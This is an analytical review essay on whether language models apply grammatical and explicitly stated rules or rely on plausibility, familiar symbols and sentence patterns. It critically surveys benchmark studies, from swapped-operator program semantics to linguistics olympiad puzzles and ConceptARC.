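Relying on plausibility is a shortcut only when the grammar settles the answer, but when the grammar leaves a choice open, a good reader should use background knowledge. Karakaş (2026), in *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning*, tested this with Turkish sentences such as one that translates as "The bodyguard of the model, who ran away from reporters, was very strong." Grammatically, either person could be the one who ran, but a fashion model is more likely to run from reporters. Background knowledge favored the noun in the model's position in half of the 40 sentences and the noun in the bodyguard's position in the other half.

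The 86 native speakers in the final sample followed these cues. They chose the noun in the bodyguard's position 26.3% of the time when plausibility opposed it and 65.2% when plausibility favored it, a shift of 38.9 points. For the language models, Karakaş compared two continuations, one for each reading, and counted the one with the higher average log-probability per token as the model's choice. Plausibility did not shift the choices of a small Turkish GPT-2. It shifted those of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model by 10 points toward the more plausible reading and those of Qwen3-30B by 20 points away from it.

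These shifts rest on very few sentences. The 10-point shift is a difference of two out of 20, and Qwen3 was tested on only ten of each kind. The models are also small or mid-sized, and they were given a different task from the human participants. A continuation may score higher because its words are common, regardless of which reading it expresses. The study is weak evidence about language models in general, but it adds a requirement that CenterBench does not test. A competent reader should ignore plausibility when the grammar settles who did what, and use it when the grammar does not.

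### When the sentence pattern is the misleading cue

In CenterBench, following the syntax gives the right answer, while familiar words mislead. Syntax can also mislead a model that has learned to associate a sentence pattern with a topic. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with "Where is Paris located?" and the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech. A model that answers "France" to both may be responding to the pattern.

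To test the idea, they trained three sizes of OLMo-2, an open model, on facts about places, people, organizations and creative works. Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own sentence pattern. They then changed the wording or used the pattern from another kind of fact. These are the results for the largest model, with 13 billion parameters:

| Wording | Usual pattern | Pattern from another kind of fact |
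|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 84% | 50% |

Replacing words with their opposites made almost no difference to accuracy, while changing the pattern cut it by more than half, so the model had clearly learned to use the pattern. But Shaib and colleagues deliberately wrote neutral training sentences, like "X has a fundamental association with Y", which leave unclear whether Y is a country, a genre or an employer. The pattern was therefore often the best available clue to which fact was needed. The experiment proves that models can learn this shortcut, but it doesn't establish that they usually do.

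The nonsense question is also less typical than it seems, since the three models gave the expected answer only 13% to 24% of the time when random words filled the usual pattern. Zewe, reporting the study for MIT News, writes that models "often" still answered correctly when the question was complete nonsense, which fits the antonym results much better than the random-word results.

Shaib and colleagues also tested models that they had not trained themselves. When GPT-4o judged the sentiment of tweets, its accuracy with synonyms was 69% on "in-domain" prompts and 36% on "cross-domain" ones. But they had sorted the prompts into these groups by whether the model answered correctly with the original wording. Prompts that failed before will tend to fail again with synonyms, so some gap between the groups was almost inevitable. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o result speculative for a different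 reason, which is that they could not confirm that the model had trained on the relevant data. They did not test reasoning models.

Familiar patterns may help with mathematics too. In *Syntactic Blind Spots*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) took word problems that five small open models had got wrong and had a language model rewrite each one in the sentence structure of a problem that the failing model had solved. The models then solved between 13% and 32% of their earlier failures on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. This is an upper limit on the effect of structure, because the paper reports no control in which the models retried the original problems, and the rewriting may have made some problems clearer as well as more familiar. The researchers also rewrote only the failures, so the gains don't account for problems that a model could solve only before rewriting.

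## Do models follow stated rules that contradict what they have learned?

The grammar that CenterBench tests and the associations that compete with it both come from training. Researchers have more control when they write the rules themselves. They state the rules in the prompt, so the model does not have to discover them, and change them so that habits from training lead to the wrong answer.

Suppose a prompt says that "+" now means subtraction. A variable *x* starts at 9, and a program runs the line "x = x + 2" three times. The rule gives 3 and habit gives 15. Other mistakes give other answers:

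| What the model does | *x* after each line | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | 7, 5, 3 | 3 |
| Ignores the rule and adds | 11, 13, 15 | 15 |
| Misreads the rule and subtracts *x* from 2 | −7, 9, −7 | −7 |
| Follows the rule once, then loses track and adds | 7, 9, 11 | 11 |

Exact match marks 15, −7 and 11 as equally wrong, although the errors have different causes. We can tell the causes apart only because the numbers in the problem were chosen so that each error gives a different answer. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces the idea with 2 + 2, which equals 4 under the usual meaning of + and 0 under the stated rule. But a model that subtracts in the wrong order also gets 0, so this example can't reveal that error.

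On longer tasks, researchers can rarely identify the cause of an error from the wrong answer alone, so they need comparisons. A model that ignores the rule because "+" is familiar should do much better when an invented symbol is given the same definition. A model that misreads the rule should fail even on a single line. A model that loses track should do well on short programs and badly on long ones, even with ordinary rules. These causes can also combine, since a longer program gives a model more chances to slip back into adding.

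### Swapped operators in a small language

Thimmaiah and colleagues cut the programming language C down to whole-number variables, arithmetic, comparisons, "if" statements and "while" loops. Their main test uses 162 programs, with a median length of 19 lines, adapted from solutions to coding problems. They replaced the variable names with random strings so that models could not use a name like "maxIter" as a clue to the answer.

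The prompt includes a *formal semantics*, a complete set of rules for what each piece of a program does, in one of two notations. *K semantics* has 36 rules, most of which handle a whole operation. Running "n = n + 1" takes three rules, which look up *n*, add, and store the result. *Small-step semantics* has 78 rules for smaller moves, such as simplifying the left side of an addition before adding. The same line takes six rule applications under the small-step rules in the paper's introductory example.

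Each semantics comes in three versions:

- *Standard*: every symbol has its usual meaning.
- *Swapped*: pairs of symbols trade meanings, including "+" with "−", "<" with ">", and "and" with "or".
- *Obfuscated*: letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which is rare in training text, replace the operators and keywords.

One sample program sets *n* to 1 and then adds 1 to it while *n* < 5. Under the standard rules, *n* ends at 5. Under the swapped rules, "<" means "greater than", so the loop never starts and *n* stays at 1.

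Predicting the final value of every variable is the simplest of the three tasks to score. This table gives the percentage of programs that some of the models got entirely right, with K semantics before the slash and small-step semantics after it.

| Model | No rules given | Standard | Swapped | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 100 / 99 | 97 / 98 | 94 / 100 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 99 / 100 | 79 / 79 | 94 / 99 |
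| o3-mini | 94 | 100 / 100 | 41 / 63 | 84 / 95 |
| QwQ 32B | 93 | 98 / 98 | 71 / 7 | 82 / 86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 32B | 84 | 93 / 95 | 21 / 3 | 72 / 77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, step by step | 75 | 75 / 77 | 3 / 2 | 56 / 48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32 | 29 / 25 | 4 / 5 | 12 / 12 |

Five of the seven reasoning models score at least 93% with the standard rules, but these high scores are no evidence that the models used the rules they were given. GPT-5-mini scores 100% with no rules in the prompt, because it has already learned what "+" means.

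On the swapped version, DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 32B falls from 95% to 3% with small-step semantics, yet it scores 77% when the symbols are obfuscated. It can evidently read most of the rules and run most of the programs, so the familiar meanings of the symbols must cause most of its failures with swapped symbols. Longer runs are unlikely to explain them, since swapping the comparisons can make a program finish sooner, as in the sample.

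Prompting Llama to work step by step makes it much better at running programs but no better at using the new meanings. Its small-step score rises from 25% to 77% with the standard meanings and falls from 5% to 2% with the swapped ones.

QwQ 32B's results show how ignoring rules and misreading them can combine. With swapped symbols, it scores 71% in K semantics but only 7% in small-step semantics, although the programs and the new meanings are the same. It seems to find small-step rules harder to use, and to rely on learned meanings instead when the symbols are familiar. Under the standard rules, those meanings still give the right answer. With obfuscated symbols, it has no learned meanings to rely on, and it scores 86%.

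To check whether the models were misreading the rules, Thimmaiah and colleagues separately asked them to match single rules with plain-English descriptions, choosing from five options. Most models were nearly perfect in all three versions. Two of the weaker ones scored only 80% to 90% on one form of the small-step test, mostly because they confused neighboring rules. These results make it unlikely that the models failed because they couldn't read the notation, but picking one rule from five is easier than finding the right ones among 78 while running a program.

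### Choosing rules and writing the whole trace

In the second task, a model receives one statement and the variables' current values, and lists the rules needed to run the statement. In the third, it writes the complete execution trace, with every rule and the values after each step. Only four models got any traces entirely right. The cells again give percentages, with K semantics before the slash and small-step after it.

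| Model | Rules, standard | Rules, swapped | Rules, obfuscated | Trace, standard | Trace, swapped | Trace, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 / 94 | 98 / 96 | 90 / 98 | 25 / 32 | 25 / 35 | 25 / 35 |
| GPT-5-mini | 92 / 80 | 83 / 81 | 82 / 81 | 20 / 17 | 14 / 15 | 17 / 17 |
| o3-mini | 93 / 80 | 65 / 72 | 84 / 67 | 19 / 5 | 3 / 3 | 13 / 2 |
| QwQ 32B | 92 / 49 | 85 / 44 | 76 / 41 | 18 / 0 | 16 / 0 | 15 / 0 |

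Thimmaiah and colleagues read the rule-choice results as more evidence of habit. That fits o3-mini's drop from 93% to 65% in K semantics, but in small-step semantics swapping the meanings changed no model's score by more than nine points. The task may be a weaker test of habit, because a model can often find the rule for "+" by matching the symbol, without noticing that the rule now subtracts.

Writing a correct trace is much harder than predicting the final state. Under the standard small-step rules, GPT-5-mini predicts the final state of every program but writes only 17% of the traces correctly. This doesn't prove that it reasoned badly in the other 83%. The median trace has 20 steps, and a model that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete only about 36% of such traces without a mistake. A model can also run a program validly in larger steps than the rules prescribe, but the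 scoring would mark that trace wrong.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's trace scores are no lower with the swapped rules than with the standard ones, so habit cannot explain its trace errors. A better explanation is that it loses track of the steps or has trouble writing out so many small ones in the required form. Its scores of 97% and 98% on final states under the swapped rules are still strong evidence that it used the stated rules, since habit would usually give wrong values.

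Even Gemini fell back on what it had learned when the programs were harder. Thimmaiah and colleagues randomly generated 165 more programs, with a median length of 794 lines. Gemini's score fell to 69% with the standard rules, 47% to 49% with the obfuscated ones, and 26% to 39% with the swapped ones. Complexity alone therefore lowered its score by about 30 points. Unfamiliar symbols lowered it by about 20 more, though part of that drop may be due to length, because the obfuscated programs take twice as many tokens. Misleading symbols lowered it by a further 8 to 23 points. All eleven models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so these figures are weak evidence of what current models can do.

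### Rules with no habit behind them

When a task uses invented symbols, models have no learned meanings to fall back on, so their failures must have another cause. In *RELIC*, published in July 2026, Petty, Hu and colleagues gave models a made-up grammar and a string of symbols and asked whether the grammar could produce the string. In one tiny grammar, a string is an A followed by a B, where A is "t43 t51" and B is "t66 t72". The grammar produces "t43 t51 t66 t72" but not "t51 t43 t66 t72".

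The test has 200 grammars, each with up to 500 rules for combining symbols, and strings of 1 to 50 symbols. Petty and colleagues ran most of the eight models in April and May 2025. The best, o3, averaged 70.4%, counting grammatical and ungrammatical strings equally, and GPT-4.1 averaged 53.9%. Since chance is 50%, the usual correction for guessing implies that o3 answered without guessing only about 41% of the time.

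Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of combining rules, and every model was at or near chance as that number approached 500. Accuracy also dropped quickly once strings reached 5 to 15 symbols, depending on the model. It is essential to average accuracy over grammatical and ungrammatical strings, because GPT-4.1-nano labeled nearly every 50-symbol string grammatical and would have looked almost perfect at that length on a test with only grammatical strings.

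In their reasoning traces, models often applied the rules properly on short strings. GPT-4.1-mini, for instance, tried every way of splitting a five-symbol string in two, used one rule three times in a row, and completed the derivation. Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the traces of the three GPT-4.1 models as rule-based if the model attempted a derivation or a proof that none exists, and as guessing if it relied on features such as the string's length. The share of rule-based traces peaked on short strings and then fell steeply as strings got longer.

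Guessing sometimes gave the right answer. One model correctly rejected a string, but did so because the string lacked a certain symbol. That symbol did not occur in the grammar, so including it would have made the string ungrammatical.

GPT-5's labels record which strategy a model attempted, not whether it applied that strategy correctly. Petty and colleagues warn that many "rule-based" traces may contain errors, so the labels probably overstate the amount of valid reasoning.

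For o3 and o4-mini, whose reasoning is hidden, they relied on its length. The work that standard parsing methods need grows in proportion to

*G* × *ℓ*³

where *G* is the number of rules and *ℓ* the length of the string. A 50-symbol string can therefore take 125 times as much work as a 10-symbol one. The models wrote more as strings grew to somewhere between 4 and 12 symbols, then wrote less, while using only about a tenth of the tokens available. Petty and colleagues call this "quiet quitting". A short trace isn't always a sign of giving up, since a model can reject some strings quickly, but a model that had found quick and valid rejections would not have been so close to chance. The evidence that o3 and o4-mini switched to guessing is good, though indirect.

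The GPT-4.1 models often abandoned the procedure or never began it, so they did not get far enough to lose their place, though the pattern looks similar. Large grammars also make the relevant rules harder to find, and a model that never finds a rule gives the same kind of wrong answer as one that ignores it. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this difficulty in *Beyond Factual Knowledge* with millions of rules that defy common sense, such as one that entering a forest sets you on fire. They report that even GPT-5.5 struggled when it had to pick the relevant rules from a large pool.

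### Valid code with the wrong structure

Li, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs*, had models write programs in a new language. This let them score several layers of the result, whereas judging a string produces only a yes or no. The programs move a robot around a grid, and the prompt supplies the grammar. The main experiment replaced keywords like "repeat" with meaningless tokens such as "v_takv" and used programs with up to ten levels of nesting.

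The hardest task was to translate detailed instructions into code. Li and colleagues scored each of the 200 programs per model on three properties:

- *Syntax*: the grammar allows the program.
- *Behavior*: running it leaves the robot in the right final state.
- *Meaning*: its parse is identical to that of the reference program.

| Model | Syntax | Behavior | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.5% | 60.0% | 39.5% |
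| GPT-5-mini | 65.0% | 60.5% | 6.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 44.5% | 38.5% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.0% | 34.5% | 19.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38.0% | 16.0% | 10.0% |

A score for behavior alone would have put GPT-5-mini level with DeepSeek-V3.2. The meaning score also penalizes models for breaking the instruction to keep the structure, even when the robot still does what it was told. Li and colleagues found that models often did this by simplifying arithmetic as they wrote, for example by replacing a calculation with its result. GPT-5-mini's score of 6% therefore doesn't mean that it misunderstood nearly all of the instructions.

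The behavior score can be too high because it is based on only one run. Some of the programs contain loops that repeat zero times, or instructions that apply only if the robot is holding a certain object. If a section never runs, a model can get it completely wrong and still leave the robot in the right place.

Another task gave the models only a target state and let them write any program that reached it. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini wrote valid code every time on this task, compared with 68.5% and 65% of the time when they had to translate instructions. They could evidently read these grammars, so most of their invalid translations probably came from losing track of a long, nested structure.

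Results at different nesting depths support that explanation. With two levels of nesting, a smaller model, MiMo-V2-Flash, wrote valid code 42% of the time, and 93% of its valid programs had the right structure. With twenty levels, those figures fell to 10% and 5%. In some failures, a model lost track of its position in the code and wrote the same block twice.

Li and colleagues also conclude that models rely on familiar keywords to guess what commands do, but the evidence is weak. Restoring ordinary keywords raised MiMo-V2-Flash's syntax score from 21.5% to 24.5% and its meaning score from 9% to 10.5%. With 200 programs, differences that small could easily be due to chance. Swapped operators are a better test of whether habit overrides a rule, because they supply a misleading cue, while meaningless keywords only remove a helpful one.

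### Exceptions to exceptions

Laws and insurance policies often contain rules of the form "A is required, unless B applies, unless C cancels B". Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested this structure with an invented law on spacecraft crews. An applicant must have 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence (*A*). People aged 60 or over are exempt (*B*), unless the mission is orbital (*C*). Anyone with 1,000 flight hours is exempt regardless (*D*). An applicant therefore passes this part of the law if

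*A* or (*B* and not *C*) or *D*

The table shows how often three models gave the right answer in three runs each in March 2026. All three applicants qualify.

| Applicant | Reason for passing | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 25, 1,500 hours, no licence, suborbital | *D* | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Age 59, 1,000 hours, no licence | *D* | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
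| Age 60, 999 hours, licence, orbital | *A* | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The errors look like misreading. Simpson and colleagues suggest that models treated the 1,000-hour exemption as if it depended on age. In the third case, Opus may have treated the loss of the age exemption as disqualifying, although the applicant met the ordinary requirement. It is less likely that the models lost track of the rule, because it has only four parts and the errors were consistent. Opus got 61 of 68 cases right, and when the researchers reran the seven failures ten times each, it got all 70 answers wrong.

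Telling Opus to consider each exemption independently reduced its wrongful rejections from seven to four, but the model then wrongly accepted 20 applicants, including one with 499 flight hours, and its accuracy dropped from 90% to 65%. The instruction seems to have made Opus more likely to approve applicants without making it better at applying the rule. Simpson and colleagues tested only one such prompt in full, and GPT-5.4 still scored 99% with it.

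Several of these results had changed about six weeks later, even though the prompt, scoring program and model names were the same. Opus 4.6 now got 67 of the 68 cases right. GPT-5.4, which had missed two of 58 questions about an invented insurance policy, now answered all of them correctly. Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 62 right to 60 on the spacecraft cases. Simpson and colleagues blame unannounced changes to the models, which is plausible, though they could not inspect the models to confirm it.

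Their company, Aethis, makes a rules engine that the paper presents as the reliable alternative, so they have an interest in showing that language models are unstable. The engine's perfect score on their own tests shows only that it agrees with reference rules written for it. But they also report results that weaken their case. On 20 new insurance questions designed to be especially hard, GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort matched the engine, and the other three configurations missed only one or two.

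They also corrected two earlier results. They had reported that GPT-5.4 got only 7 of 11 nested-exception questions right at low effort. They withdrew this result after a new run gave 11 of 11 and they could find no saved program that produced the original figure. They had also reported 3 of 11 for GPT-5.3, but its real score was 7. The test program had cut off some responses before the answer appeared and counted them as wrong.

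## When the rule must be discovered, do correct answers show that it was found?

When a prompt states the rule, researchers know which rule the model is supposed to apply. In other tasks, the model sees only examples and has to work out the rule from them. Correct answers are harder to interpret in these tasks because several rules may fit the same examples.

Linguistics olympiads, which are contests for secondary-school students, consist of such tasks. A typical problem gives some words or sentences in a language that the contestants almost certainly don't know, along with translations, and asks for translations of new ones. The data must contain everything a solver needs. Here is a tiny invented problem:

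- *pako* "bird", *pakopa* "birds"
- *tilu* "river", *tiluti* "rivers"

What are the plurals of *meso* "stone" and *brano* "tree"? At least three rules fit the data.

| To form the plural, add a copy of | *meso* | *brano* |
|---|---|---|
| the first syllable | mesome | branobra |
| the first two letters | mesome | branobr |
| the first consonant and the first vowel | mesome | branoba |

A solver who writes "mesome" may have found any of the three rules. Asking for the plural of *brano* would separate them, but the question would be unfair because the data don't favor any one answer. Adding the pair *klipu* "hand" and *klipukli* "hands" rules out every rule in the table except the syllable rule. But a rule outside the table, copying everything up to and including the first vowel, still fits. It differs from the syllable rule only on words like *santu*, whose plural would be *santusan* under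 the syllable rule and *santusa* under this one.

Real problems often contain barely enough data to infer the rules. In *UNVEILING*, Choudhary, Srivatsa and colleagues (2025) labeled the grammatical features that a solver must work out in 64 olympiad-style puzzles. The examples in an average puzzle were only just sufficient for nearly half of its features. The ten models they tested, now old, did worse on puzzles with more of these features.

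Many questions also require only part of the grammar. In a puzzle on Bangime, a language of Mali, most of the models answered every question correctly except the one involving an affix that marks person. Their other correct answers could not be used to tell whether they had identified the affix. Consistency across questions was more informative. Choudhary and colleagues found that the better models applied a word-building rule either throughout a puzzle or not at all, while the weaker models' correct answers were scattered and looked like chance matches.

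### The IOL-AI Challenge

Sánchez and colleagues tested models on the five individual problems from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad before anyone outside the olympiad had seen them. The problems covered sounds and spelling in Central Alaskan Yup'ik, color words in Yélî Dnye, word order and other syntax in Iquito, kinship terms in Sakurabiat, and verb forms in Komnzo. In an open competition, 46 teams made 731 submissions, each limited to one modest graphics chip and 30 minutes of running time. The researchers also tested larger models without these limits.

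The automatic score considered only the final answers. It combined exact match (EM) with chrF, a measure of overlap in short strings of characters that gives partial credit to a nearly correct word:

automatic score = √(chrF × EM)

Claude Opus 4.8 had a chrF of 82.9 and an exact-match score of 68.1, which gives 75.1.

Members of the official olympiad jury then graded answers from five systems without knowing which model had produced each one. They used the same grading schemes as for the human contestants, with up to 20 points per problem and separate points for the answers and for explaining each main rule. At least two jurors graded every problem and resolved disagreements by discussion.

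| System | Jury | Automatic | Level among the 255 contestants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 | Gold medal, fourth place |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 60.5 | 56.4 | Silver medal |
| Best answers of four mid-size open models, chosen with the answer key | 20.3 | 33.5 | Below honorable mention |
| Best resource-limited entry | 5.9 | 19.8 | Bottom 5% |
| Eleventh-ranked resource-limited entry | 2.5 | 14.6 | Bottom 5% |

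Most of the systems were so far apart that even a crude measure would have ranked them in the same order as the jury. The jury's scores were more spread out than the automatic ones, spanning 77 points compared with 60.5.

Partial credit for overlapping characters explains some of this. On tasks where none of the top ten resource-limited entries got any answer fully right, their chrF scores were often between 23 and 53. A system can get some overlap just by copying words from the problem. The jury gave such answers little credit. It also rewarded correct analyses in the stronger systems' explanations, which the automatic score ignored.

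The disagreement is larger on individual problems. The combined answers of the mid-size models earned 56% of the automatic marks for Komnzo but only 27.5% of the jury's. For Yup'ik, the figures were 19% and 22.5%. An automatic score can therefore be a poor guide to which problems a system understood, even when it ranks whole systems well.

The jury's low marks for the small systems don't prove that their correct answers were lucky. The published totals combine points for answers and explanations, and a system built only to produce answers will lose explanation points whether or not it used the rules. The teams were competing on the automatic score, and many submitted explanations that followed a template or repeated one sentence. The researchers chose the eleventh-ranked entry for grading because its explanations had some structure.

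The top ten entries did better at translating Komnzo into English than at any other task, but none got a single translation from English into Komnzo exactly right. A solver may recognize a verb from a few of its parts, but to produce the verb it must get every part right. Correct translations into the unfamiliar language are therefore better evidence that the solver found the whole rule.

### What the jury noticed

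The models sometimes explained the same data differently from one task to the next. In early tasks on Yélî Dnye, Gemini proposed that the language forms words for objects by doubling color words. In a later task about how the color words are derived, Gemini switched to the correct analysis, in which doubling produces some color words and comparison produces others.

Sánchez and colleagues take this as a sign that Gemini could find the right rules but had not done so in the earlier tasks. The researchers may have encouraged the inconsistency by prompting for a separate explanation of each task, whereas contestants explain the whole problem. The later question also contained a hint, since asking how color words are derived implies that they come from other words and not the reverse.

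In the Komnzo problem, no model isolated *-a-*, a piece that appears in verbs about the non-recent past. Claude Opus 4.8 still earned 16 of the 20 points. A solver could get many forms right by treating the vowel as part of a neighboring piece, if the examples contain the same combination. Missing the rule would cause an error only when a question required a new combination.

Gemini also divided a Komnzo verb in the wrong place. The stem meaning "call" is *-s-*, but Gemini took it to be *-näs-* and so needed an extra rule that shortens it to *-äs-* after *w*. This analysis fitted the forms in the problem, as all three plural rules fit *pako* and *tilu*, but it was more complicated than necessary. The jurors found that human contestants tended to build one compact analysis of all the data, while the models more often reasoned from one task to the next.

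The rules and answers that fewer contestants got right were generally also the ones that fewer models got right, with a rank correlation of 0.57.

### Did the models already know the languages?

A model could also get answers right by remembering something about the language. The problems were new, but short Wikipedia articles describe all five languages, and web collections used for training contain small amounts of text in Yup'ik and Yélî Dnye. In multiple-choice tests with four options, nine large models answered 73% to 94% of the questions about the languages correctly and picked out the real word from among fakes 38% to 75% of the time.

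Across the nine models, this knowledge correlated only weakly (0.38) with success on the olympiad problems. GPT-5.6 Sol recognized far more words than Claude Opus 4.8 but scored lower on the problems.

Sánchez and colleagues then removed each language's name and background information from the problems and ran seven models three times. Opus's automatic score fell from 60.1 to 57.2. The changes for the seven models ranged from a drop of 11.7 points to a gain of 7.4, and all could be due to chance. But the 95% interval for Opus runs from a loss of 15.2 points to a gain of 10, so the test does not rule out a substantial effect.

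Yélî Dnye was the only language for which the average drop, 5.8 points, was clearly more than chance. Even there, the models may not have been using outside knowledge, because removing the language's name also removed a clue. "Dnye" means "language", and one of the answers required that word.

The models could still have recognized a language from its words after its name was removed. The experiment is therefore good evidence that they did not depend heavily on the names, but weaker evidence that they relied only on the data in the problem. Open models often mentioned related languages in their traces. For Yélî Dnye, they considered patterns from Papuan and Austronesian languages, although the problem stated that it has no known relatives.

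### Checklists of rules

Because expert juries are expensive, Lian, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried a cheaper way to grade explanations in *LingBench++*, using 96 olympiad problems from 2003 to 2024. They broke each official solution into a checklist of rules by hand, then had a language model count how many of those rules a solver's explanation described correctly. By default, the answers and the rules each count for half of the score.

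On single attempts, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.38 out of 1 and o4-mini 0.19. Equivalent runs of Gemini scored between 0.35 and 0.41, so small differences between systems mean little. The combined score also hides the difference between answering correctly and stating the rules, which matters most here. A model that gets every answer right but states no rules scores 0.5, and so does a model that states every rule but gets every answer wrong. Reporting the two halves of the score separately would distinguish these two models.

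Like a gold derivation, a checklist can penalize valid alternatives. If the official solution to the invented problem is "copy the first syllable", a grader may reject "copy everything up to the first vowel", even though both fit the data.

Lian and colleagues also propose grading how a solver found the rules, including whether its hypotheses were plausible and whether it noticed contradictions. They demonstrate this on a single problem about ambiguous newspaper headlines, which is too little to tell whether the grades are reliable.

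### Right grids from the wrong rule

ConceptARC is a set of puzzles made of colored grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, and makes the same change to a new grid. Every puzzle is about one of 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three models for the new grid and the rule. They classified each rule by hand as correct and intended, correct but unintended, or incorrect. An unintended rule works on all the examples but doesn't use the concept the puzzle is about.

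The models received the grids as text, with a digit for each color, so they could sort colors as numbers. In one puzzle, the solver has to pick out the color in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead found the digits that occur least often, sorted them, and returned the second smallest. This rule fitted the examples and happened to give the right answer. In another puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the shapes by size and then by color digit, and removed the first two. This rule also fitted the examples but gave a wrong answer on the new grid.

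| Solver | Right grids | Share of right grids with an unintended or incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73% | about 7% |

The gap between people and models is less certain than it looks. About 19% of the human rules given with correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those were unintended or incorrect, the human figure would be about 26%, close to o3's. That is unlikely, but the true figure could well be above 7%. People also saw pictures instead of digits, so they could not have used digits as a cue. The classification was fairly reliable, with a kappa of 0.70 between annotators.

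When the models received pictures, they found the rule more often than they produced the right answer. The best of them, o3, stated an intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. Some failures therefore came from misreading or misdrawing the grids rather than from missing the rule.

*Right Answers, Wrong Reasons*, another study of the same puzzles, used a judge model to score the understanding shown in each trace, regardless of whether the final grid was right. The judge's score and the grid's correctness disagreed in 38% of 480 attempts. That figure includes both right answers with flawed reasoning and wrong answers with sound reasoning, so it doesn't measure how often right answers were lucky. The judge's mistakes would also add to the disagreements.

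Asking more questions about each rule avoids the need to grade explanations. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with three example pairs and ten test grids. Before testing models, they checked every puzzle by hand and fixed the 6.2% in which the rule was inconsistent or the examples didn't settle it. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one test grid in 93.2% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.2%.

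The model got 63.5% of the individual grids right. If it had the same independent chance on every grid, it would solve at least one grid in almost every puzzle and all ten in about 1% of puzzles. Instead, its successes were concentrated in certain puzzles. We would expect this if it found the full rule for some puzzles and not for others, but some rules may also be easier to carry out.

The 23.2% probably understates how often the model found the rule. A model that has found the rule and applies it correctly to 95% of grids would get all ten grids right in only about 60% of the puzzles. It would therefore help to know whether the wrong grids contain random slips or all follow the same wrong rule.

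### Stating a rule and acting on it

Hero's Journey, a text adventure by Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), tests whether models can both state a hidden rule and act on it. In one version, a warrior must defeat a guardian with the right weapon, whose size depends on the guardian's class and whose color depends on its role. A ranger requires a colossal weapon and a berserker requires a grey one, so a guardian who is both requires a colossal grey weapon. The model reads accounts of earlier fights with guardians that had other combinations of class and role, and then has to buy the weapon, travel to the castle and fight.

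The accounts always contain enough information to recover the rule. If they showed only that a ranger-prophet requires a large red weapon and a captain-chirurgeon a short purple one, a reader could not tell whether class or role determines the size. The researchers therefore include pairs of guardians that share one attribute and differ in the other.

A model could eventually succeed by trying every weapon, so the score for acting also depends on the number of attempts. If trying everything would take at most *N* attempts and the model succeeds on attempt *t*, its efficiency is

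(*N*/*t* − 1) / (*N* − 1)

With nine possible weapons, succeeding on the first attempt gives an efficiency of 1, on the third 0.25, and on the ninth 0. The researchers multiply the efficiency by the success rate. They also separately ask the model to describe the rule, and a judge model grades the description from 0 to 2. Its grades agreed with those of two human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

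Six models attempted eight tasks, four about choosing a weapon and four about hidden steps, such as performing a ritual before buying something. Models that described the rule better also tended to act better, with a rank correlation of 0.54. The correlation was 0.72 for the weapon tasks and 0.36 for the hidden-step tasks, though the weaker result could be due to chance. Among the seven people who took part, the correlation was 0.85.

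Some models had trouble acting on what they had worked out. On the tasks with hidden steps, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy when asked directly for the right procedure was 0.27 higher than its score for carrying it out. Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.11 higher on carrying out the procedure than when asked for it, perhaps because it could learn from failed attempts. The two scores aren't fully comparable, since only the score for carrying out the procedure gives partial credit for succeeding on a later attempt.

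### Inferring a rule from the output alone

In some experiments, researchers infer from the output whether the model used a rule, without asking it to state the rule. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) did this with invented languages in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*. Their prompts described the rules but gave no example outputs, so the experiments test whether a model can follow a rule, not whether it can discover one. They are still relevant to how much we can infer from a correct output.

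One prompt described a language built from letter pairs that are rare in English, such as "qw", and asked for a story in it. A control prompt listed the same pairs but asked for a story in ordinary English. In GPT-4o's stories, a median of 57% of all letter pairs came from the list under the first prompt, compared with 0.2% under the control. Listing the pairs in the prompt therefore can't by itself explain the result. Llama, a model without instruction training, showed no reliable difference between the two prompts.

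The hardest task was a translation with about 17 constraints, whose correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen3 had a median score of 0.65 when it reasoned first, GPT-4o had 0.06, and two other models had 0. Qwen3 sometimes matched the answer keys exactly.

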